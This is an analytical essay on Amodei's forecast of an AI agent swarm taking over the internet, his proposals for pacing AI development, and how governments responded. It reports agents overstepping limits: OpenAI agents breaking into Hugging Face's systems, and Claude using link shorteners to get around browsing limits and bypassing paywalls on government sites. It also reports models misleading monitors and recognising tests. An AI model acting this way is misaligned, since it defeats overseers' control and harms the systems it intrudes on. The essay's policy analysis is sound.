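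Delangue's business depends on freely available models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. His account still shows a drawback of safeguards, because a rule that stops attackers from studying malicious code also stops their victims from studying it. One remedy is to place fewer restrictions on trusted defenders, which OpenAI had already begun to do.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the most optimistic about defence. In *The Defender's Window*, he argues that companies that act decisively and equip their security teams with AI can make the internet safer than it has ever been. He also warns that every company's neglected software contains serious hidden flaws, which defenders must find before attackers do.

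The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, even though it is a technology company with skilled engineers. Schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to install better defences, and many of the cameras and routers in today's botnets have nobody maintaining them. AI may therefore protect the most important targets fairly well and still leave a swarm plenty of devices to hijack. That would make a very large botnet more likely than a takeover of the internet.

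However, defenders can defeat a botnet without repairing every device. They can seize the computers that send it commands, as the three governments did in March. A swarm could try to replace those computers faster than the authorities took them down. Whether it would succeed is perhaps the least explored part of Amodei's forecast.

### When the forecast falls due

Six months from the essay is 12 March 2027, and twelve months is 12 September 2027. Amodei said what a swarm "could be capable of", so the absence of a disaster would not prove him wrong. These are reasonable ways to judge the possible outcomes:

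| What has happened by 12 September 2027 | How the forecast did |
| --- | --- |
| Agents that nobody directed control systems on which much of the internet depends, and defenders can't remove them | It came true |
| No takeover has happened, but a realistic test shows that a swarm could carry one out | It was right about capability |
| Agents hijack millions of devices, and defenders regain control within weeks | It was right about the direction but exaggerated the scale |
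| People use AI agents to build the largest botnet yet | It did not come true, because Amodei described a misaligned swarm and this would be misuse |
| Swarms still break into a few companies at a time | It failed, unless a slowdown or better safeguards explain why |

The exception in the last row makes the forecast hard to refute. Amodei published the forecast to persuade companies to slow down and take more care, so if they do and no takeover happens, he can say the warning worked. Tests on sealed-off copies of real networks could check the forecast better than waiting, because they would measure what a swarm can do even if none ever escapes.

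Most of the evidence from the first three months is about safeguards. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more misbehaviour by Claude. The model had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

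Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the summer's break-ins and said they had minimal impact. The cases are poor evidence that agents are close to seizing the internet, but they show that models were still ignoring limits months after the companies started looking for the problem.

The reaction was faster than in the summer. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal tests (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026), and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, which gives companies another reason to be careful.

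The evidence on capability is less reassuring, since a group found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. But none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have described involved a lasting botnet or came near the scale of Mirai. A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 therefore looks unlikely. Another swarm breaking into several companies before anyone notices looks much more likely, because OpenAI's agents have already done almost exactly that.

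## What he says safe development requires

In January 2026, Amodei wanted a mix of voluntary action by companies and laws that bind everyone, with any intervention as narrowly targeted as possible. By November, he was proposing that a government agency be able to stop a company from training a model.

### Safeguards and disclosure

For the voluntary part, Amodei relied on layers of protection, such as Claude's training and its classifiers. In the CBS interview, he compared them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but something that slips through one will probably hit the next. If five safeguards each missed one dangerous act in ten, and they failed independently, only one dangerous act in 100,000 would get past all five. In practice, safeguards can fail together, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also misled its monitors.

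The laws he favoured at that stage required companies to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported such state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei told CBS that Anthropic was the only company to clearly back California's SB 53.

In his June essay Amodei explained why he had not asked for more than disclosure. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a better law later. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own rules, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the effort while the rules left out some of the biggest risks. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but disclosure alone can't stop a company from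 releasing a model it has openly described as dangerous.

### Compulsory tests

By June, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted rules like those for aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and automated research that could hasten them. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

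Amodei left open whether a government agency would do the testing or license private firms to do it. The choice matters because private testers who depend on AI companies for business have a reason to be lenient. A similar conflict of interest arose in aviation when the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

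The June proposal had a larger gap, since the government could intervene only when a company wanted to release a model. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and controls a model, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

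### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Anthropic had begun to discuss a slowdown before the attack. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wanted AI developers and governments to have the option of slowing or pausing development together. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found that the idea lacked detail.

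In July, employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei took up the phrase in September, using "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

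In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. He considers the models of 2023 too simple for useful alignment experiments, but thinks today's are well suited to them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and used it to improve alignment. The delay would also give the public time to decide how society should use the technology.

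Amodei is probably right about the experiments, but people could have used a pause in 2023 for other work. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were still no standards for what outside evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Lawyers and officials could have worked on those questions without a powerful model to study.

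People now disagree about whether a year or two is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", thinks making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's own experience is mixed. The company eliminated blackmail in its tests within months, which suggests that a year can achieve a lot, but a later model developed worse faults that the company's pre-release checks missed.

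### The three steps of September

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies.
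2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. By November Amodei was describing this step as coordination with China that left chip export controls in place, and he welcomed a new US-Chinese hotline for reporting incidents.

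The second and third steps depend on the first, because nobody can enforce a speed limit without knowing how fast a company is moving. Amodei told CBS that evaluators could also help set the limit by telling companies what pace the evaluators could keep up with. That would give companies a reason to pay for more evaluators, since a larger team could keep up with faster work. The third step is the vaguest. Lifland notes that Amodei's November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly.

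### The evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had begun working with employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

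Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company looks for in evaluators. They need to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has a commercial interest in businesses trusting AI because it earns money by helping them adopt it.

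In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges says he thinks METR can't hold Anthropic to account. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

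The most serious objection is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't make them leave. The complaint about social ties is also fair, though METR published a report on OpenAI that embarrassed the company. A law requiring access would remedy the lack of authority, and Amodei asked for one in November.

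### The five principles of November

In his November essay, Amodei gave "an early outline" of a law for companies at or near the frontier. It goes further than the June proposal because it covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls it close to a license to train.

| Principle | What companies would face | Who would enforce it | Still to settle |
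| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | They assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | The companies write the assessments, and evaluators or regulators see the sensitive details | How bad an assessment must be before work has to stop |
| Testing and auditing | Outsiders test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Government agencies or testers they license, with government power to block a release or a training run | What counts as an unacceptable risk |
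| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company and check that its safety practices operate as described | The law compels access | Who pays the evaluators and what they may publish |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model can't help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait | How much more capable a model must be |
| Pacing | They can't train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold without matching gains in safety | A qualified agency | Where the thresholds lie and how to measure safety |

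Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### How much time a speed limit would buy

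The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei says recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and he sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would then build the next, with no human involved or able to follow the work. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. A waiting period would separate these two cases without requiring regulators to judge each use of AI.

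If a company finished a much better model every four months, or about 120 days, a 60-day wait would make its best model unavailable for research into new capabilities half of the time, and a 90-day wait three quarters of the time. The rule would be more restrictive if progress accelerated. If a better model arrived every month, a company with a 60-day wait would always be using a model about two generations behind its best for this research.

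A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to count. It could also present capability research as safety research, if the law made the same exception for safety and security work that Anthropic makes in its own version. The two often overlap. A model that finds faults in training tasks, for example, makes its successor both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators would have to decide which purpose a project served.

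Lifland has estimated the effect with a computer model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering even small improvements, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but if they are roughly right, the speed limit would provide less than half of the single extra year Amodei hopes for.

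The fifth principle would therefore matter most. In September, according to Parekh, Amodei suggested two ways to pace AI development. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, or block models that become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. He now prefers blocking, because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

Lifland prefers to limit computing power. He thinks the science of assessing risk is so immature that decisions to block a model will inevitably be disputed. His objection is strong, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure alignment. But a limit on computing power is cruder and would slow careful companies as much as careless ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with an even simpler measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Governments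 could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the measures Amodei announced on 30 November:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable.
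- It has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
- Dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following.
- It has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
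- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improve.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes this difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four.

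The six-week delay sounds more impressive but probably matters less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the model may be better when training starts. Lifland's model suggests that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic, which will judge its own progress, will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" by January.

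In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary code, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei's June essay offers a partial defence of revising such codes, since a company learns which of its rules matter. That justifies replacing a bad rule with a better one, but doesn't explain why a company that fears losing control of AI should give up its promise to stop. The November measures are again unilateral, but include no rule for when Anthropic would have to stop.

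Anthropic also kept releasing models. In September, CBS asked Amodei whether slowing down meant that the company would stop releasing more advanced ones. He said it did not, and that each generation needed proper testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks later, on 9 November. It announced the pause in general releases three weeks after that, so the pause has done the company little harm so far.

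### Antitrust law and rivals who do not slow

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised in June. Felstead had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from testing models together or sharing safety information.

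Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and told CBS that companies must discuss the pace of releases with the government present. His November outline largely avoids this problem, because companies don't have to agree on anything if a law orders them all to wait 60 days.

A law would also help with the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. An AI company that carries on can take the lead if its rivals slow down, and avoids falling behind if they don't. Every company therefore races, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

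The real situation is less hopeless because companies can watch one another and respond. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September and called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's November essay, though it proposed no waiting period or enforcement. Embedded evaluators could make such promises more credible by confirming that a rival had slowed down.

They can't do that in China without China's consent. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. But by his own estimate, which Parekh reports, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and he wants an extra year or two. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety, it might not have enough time. Export controls would have to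 widen the lead, or China would have to slow down too. Lifland takes the second view and thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Why he opposes a halt

Amodei opposes a halt for the same reasons he builds AI. He does not want to lose its benefits, above all in medicine, or let authoritarian states build it first, and he believes people can build it safely. He told CBS that a permanent ban would not be stable because other countries would keep developing the technology, and he rejected a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence.

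These reasons are stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary pause. A cure delayed by two years would still arrive, though people would die waiting for it, as they would under pacing. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder because developers might have to resume in a worse position. That could happen if China used the time to catch up, so Lifland's plan depends on negotiators noticing quickly that the talks were failing.

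The difference between pacing and pausing is also smaller than Amodei's language suggests. Under his fifth principle, an agency could block a company's next model for years if the company couldn't make it safe enough. He even says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company of that.

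## How governments responded

Most of Amodei's proposals depend on people outside the industry, because only a government can make a reluctant company slow down. On 23 September 2026 he presented some of these proposals to the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members, and each can veto the Council's decisions.

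### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting while ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which can be used for harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

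Amodei, who spoke by video, also argued that the subject belonged there. Stanciuc reports that Amodei called AI the most important global security issue and thought its dangers too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) quote him in *Tech leaders to UN*: "If managed poorly, I even believe AI could be a risk to humanity as ..." He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe.

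Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned UN members that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He told members that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports.

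The other two speakers agreed that AI was dangerous but criticised the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to The Next Web's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

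Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour over the summer. That is a good answer to doubts about what happened, but the experts could not confirm Amodei's forecasts of much worse incidents.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the agents' main target in July, warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He wanted more freely available models and suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents do.

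The Council heard from no Chinese company. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that day that both firms were expected to brief members, but later accounts list only the four Western speakers.

### Amodei's requests

Amodei asked for cooperation in three areas. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted a way for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that other states keep their commitments. He also wanted common standards for testing models and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security.

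The ban sounds like the easiest to agree on, partly because most countries have already joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its members to develop such weapons with or without AI. But the convention has no inspectors, and a terrorist would ignore it. A new ban would therefore add little unless it also required governments to make AI companies install safeguards. The Council imposed a similar requirement in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540 with American support. That resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

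Verification would be much harder than notification, because each side would have to learn enough about the other's models to judge them but not enough to copy them. A state can report an incident without opening its datacentres to anyone.

These requests are modest for someone warning of a risk to all humanity. Amodei repeated his call to slow AI down, but none of the agreements he proposed would slow it on its own. He was probably being realistic about what rival governments could accept as a first step, and a testing standard would have to exist before anyone could use it to limit the pace of AI development.

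### How the members replied

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, gave the warmest reply. He said the companies were admitting they could not prevent disaster alone, and governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Miliband promised to seek a single set of global safety standards there. However, the G20 usually acts by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia.

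The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing. Barrot wanted countries to write the rules together within the UN. His comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because the UN's first plan to control atomic energy failed in the 1940s and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. Amodei told the same meeting that a country of geniuses in a datacenter might be one or two years away.

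Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with a new structure of global governance. He also offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. De Mooij quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Kratsios rejected some things that Amodei had not requested. Amodei also opposes a pause, and governments could agree on testing standards or incident reports without creating a new global authority. But verification would be difficult without a body that every side trusted, and Kratsios and Amodei do disagree on that point.

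China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation and warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also called for public regulation of technology companies and described AI as a shared asset for humanity (Afreen, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

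Fu wanted something quite different from Amodei, despite China's apparent agreement with him on global rules. He urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and which cannot then be recalled. He also criticised countries that form a technological clique and make others take sides. That criticism largely applies to Amodei's plan, in which democracies coordinate first and deny China advanced chips.

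Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to be based on consensus. The US and Russian positions make binding rules from the Council unlikely, since either country could veto them. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that the Council could not wait for a catastrophe before preparing defences, but also warned against over-regulation.

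### The UN after the meeting

AI also came up in the General Assembly's debate that month, where 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five speakers four years earlier. De Mooij describes three kinds of diplomacy happening at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and new UN processes open to every country.

Two months later, on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for much of what Amodei had wanted. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common minimum standards for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and independent oversight. He also said that AI's makers should be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. That he was still asking for these measures suggests governments had settled little since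 September.

Guterres and many governments also worry about dangers that Amodei did not stress at the Council. Guterres wants a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and human control over every decision to use nuclear weapons. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that AI might soon start deciding what happens on the battlefield. Amodei is more cautious about banning autonomous weapons because he thinks democracies may need them. A UN agreement on AI could therefore make progress on drones without addressing the loss of control he fears most.

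### Washington's measures in June

The United States had tightened its control of frontier AI months before Kratsios rejected global control. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

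That same month, Amodei was asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The withdrawal showed that officials could already do so, though not through the uniform tests he wanted. Congress created export controls to restrict what goes abroad, so they are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe.

In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what would cause officials to hold back a model or whether they treat all companies alike. A company may also find it hard to decline a voluntary request from a government that has recently taken a competitor's products off the market.

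The administration's position is less hands-off than its speeches suggest. It objects to foreigners having a say over American AI, and it has been willing to interfere with American companies when it sees a reason to.

### Trump and the hotline with China

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, Trump praised AI as "superintelligence" and said that the United States would reject efforts to control it, which he presented as part of winning the race with China. But Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already discussed a "notification mechanism" with the Chinese for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz's earlier account of the meeting. Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day Amodei spoke to the Council. The White House then announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei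 applauded the hotline in November.

Notification has advanced further than Amodei's other requests to the Council, though only between two countries. It may be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If a swarm of agents escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. The Americans could call quickly to explain what had happened and help the bank's engineers stop the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis.

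However, governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about an incident that the company responsible has not noticed or reported. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A hotline would therefore work better alongside a law on disclosure and monitoring inside the companies.

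### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei attended with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

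The companies agreed to four layers of oversight for frontier AI: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and scrutiny by each company's board (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). In three of these layers, the company would largely supervise itself. The external audits matter most because an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem that would delay a product. Their value depends on who chooses the auditors and what happens when an auditor finds something wrong.

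The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it morally binding and says that the signatories did not rule out later legislation. Public promises can still have some legal effect, since US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and regulators have used it against firms that broke their own privacy policies. But a company could simply announce that it was leaving the accord.

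Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also issued an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The administration uses the idea of superhuman AI mainly to advertise American success, whereas Amodei treats it in his essays as a reason for caution.

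Amodei later wrote that the accord had called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The similarity is loose, because an auditor may examine a company's records only once a year, while an embedded evaluator is present when engineers decide to ignore an alert.

His participation is also a little awkward. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that six days earlier he and Altman had told the Security Council that voluntary restraint was not enough. He could fairly answer that a weak agreement is better than none while Congress does nothing. But politicians may treat the accord as a reason not to pass a law. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, made comparable promises to President Biden, and more than three years later Congress had still not turned them into a general law on frontier AI.

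### Congress and the bill to ban superintelligence

The most drastic proposal in Congress goes well beyond what Amodei wants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the list of traits was so broad that the bill would criminalise AI already in use.

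Amodei's objection to a ban in a single country, that other countries would carry on, is a serious one. A milder version applies to his own speed limit, because an American law would not slow China either. But a short delay might use up only part of the American lead, whereas the sponsors of a ban would need other countries to join before the lead ran out.

The two sides may be moving closer. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress, and later that month Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent its full form. They would still disagree about the partial form, in which AI helps human researchers build its successor. Amodei would allow this after a waiting period, but a strict ban might not. Sanders has not softened his position. Newsweek reported that in early December he called AI a national emergency and again demanded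 a pause and a ban.

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Amodei published his five principles on 30 November, too late for this Congress to do much with them, and they were coolly received outside Anthropic. A law based on them would also need a president willing to sign it. Trump's record since June suggests he would accept government power over individual models more readily than a legal limit on how fast American companies may advance.

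### California's lawsuit

The states have gone further than Congress, first by passing the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A lawsuit can make a company pay for a past failure without a new law. Courts often consider whether the harm was foreseeable, because they are reluctant to punish a company for an accident that no careful person would have anticipated. California has some evidence that the attack was foreseeable, since one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs more than a month earlier. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted what hundreds of agents would do together, and one of METR's investigators wrote that the attack had surprised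 her.

That defence will be weaker next time, because Amodei has publicly told every AI company that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage. A company whose agents did such damage in 2027 could hardly call it unforeseeable, and the same would apply to Anthropic. His warnings may influence companies through the courts, whatever Congress does.

A court case is a limited way to govern AI. It could take years, and it would mainly establish what OpenAI should have done in July 2026, with models that will be obsolete by the verdict. It is also of little use against the worst outcomes Amodei describes, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that ended society.

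### Warnings and incidents as causes

Several of these responses began too early for Amodei's September warnings to have caused them. The June measures came before his call to slow down and the attack on Hugging Face. The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel in 2025. China published the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September, two days after his essay, and must have been preparing it for much longer. Bessent discussed a notification mechanism with China before Amodei asked the Council for one.

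Neither the warnings nor the incidents seem to have changed the American position on global governance. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He gave essentially the same answer a year later, after the attack on Hugging Face and while the heads of two leading American AI companies were asking for international rules.

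The July incidents are a more likely cause of the other government responses than Amodei's warnings. California's suit is about the attack. The attack also helps explain the timing and content of the Council meeting, where Bengio built his speech around it and Delangue spoke as a victim. Governments can dismiss a forecast from an executive with a commercial interest more easily than a break-in that independent investigators have examined.

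Amodei's influence is easiest to see in what people said. Miliband explicitly answered the companies' leaders, and his reply would have been much harder to make if they had told the Council that everything was under control. Amodei may also have influenced the accord, which appeared 17 days after he proposed outside evaluators for the whole industry. But outside audits were already an old idea, and the evidence for a connection is mostly his own remark that the steps were similar.

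The effects of Amodei's September essay can't be completely separated from those of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote the essay partly because of the attack, and some of what followed might have happened without the essay. He also gave officials a way to interpret the attack, as an early sign of something larger rather than one company's embarrassing mistake. British and French ministers accepted that interpretation, while the White House treated the same events as a matter for American companies to handle and, where China was concerned, one to handle through a telephone line.

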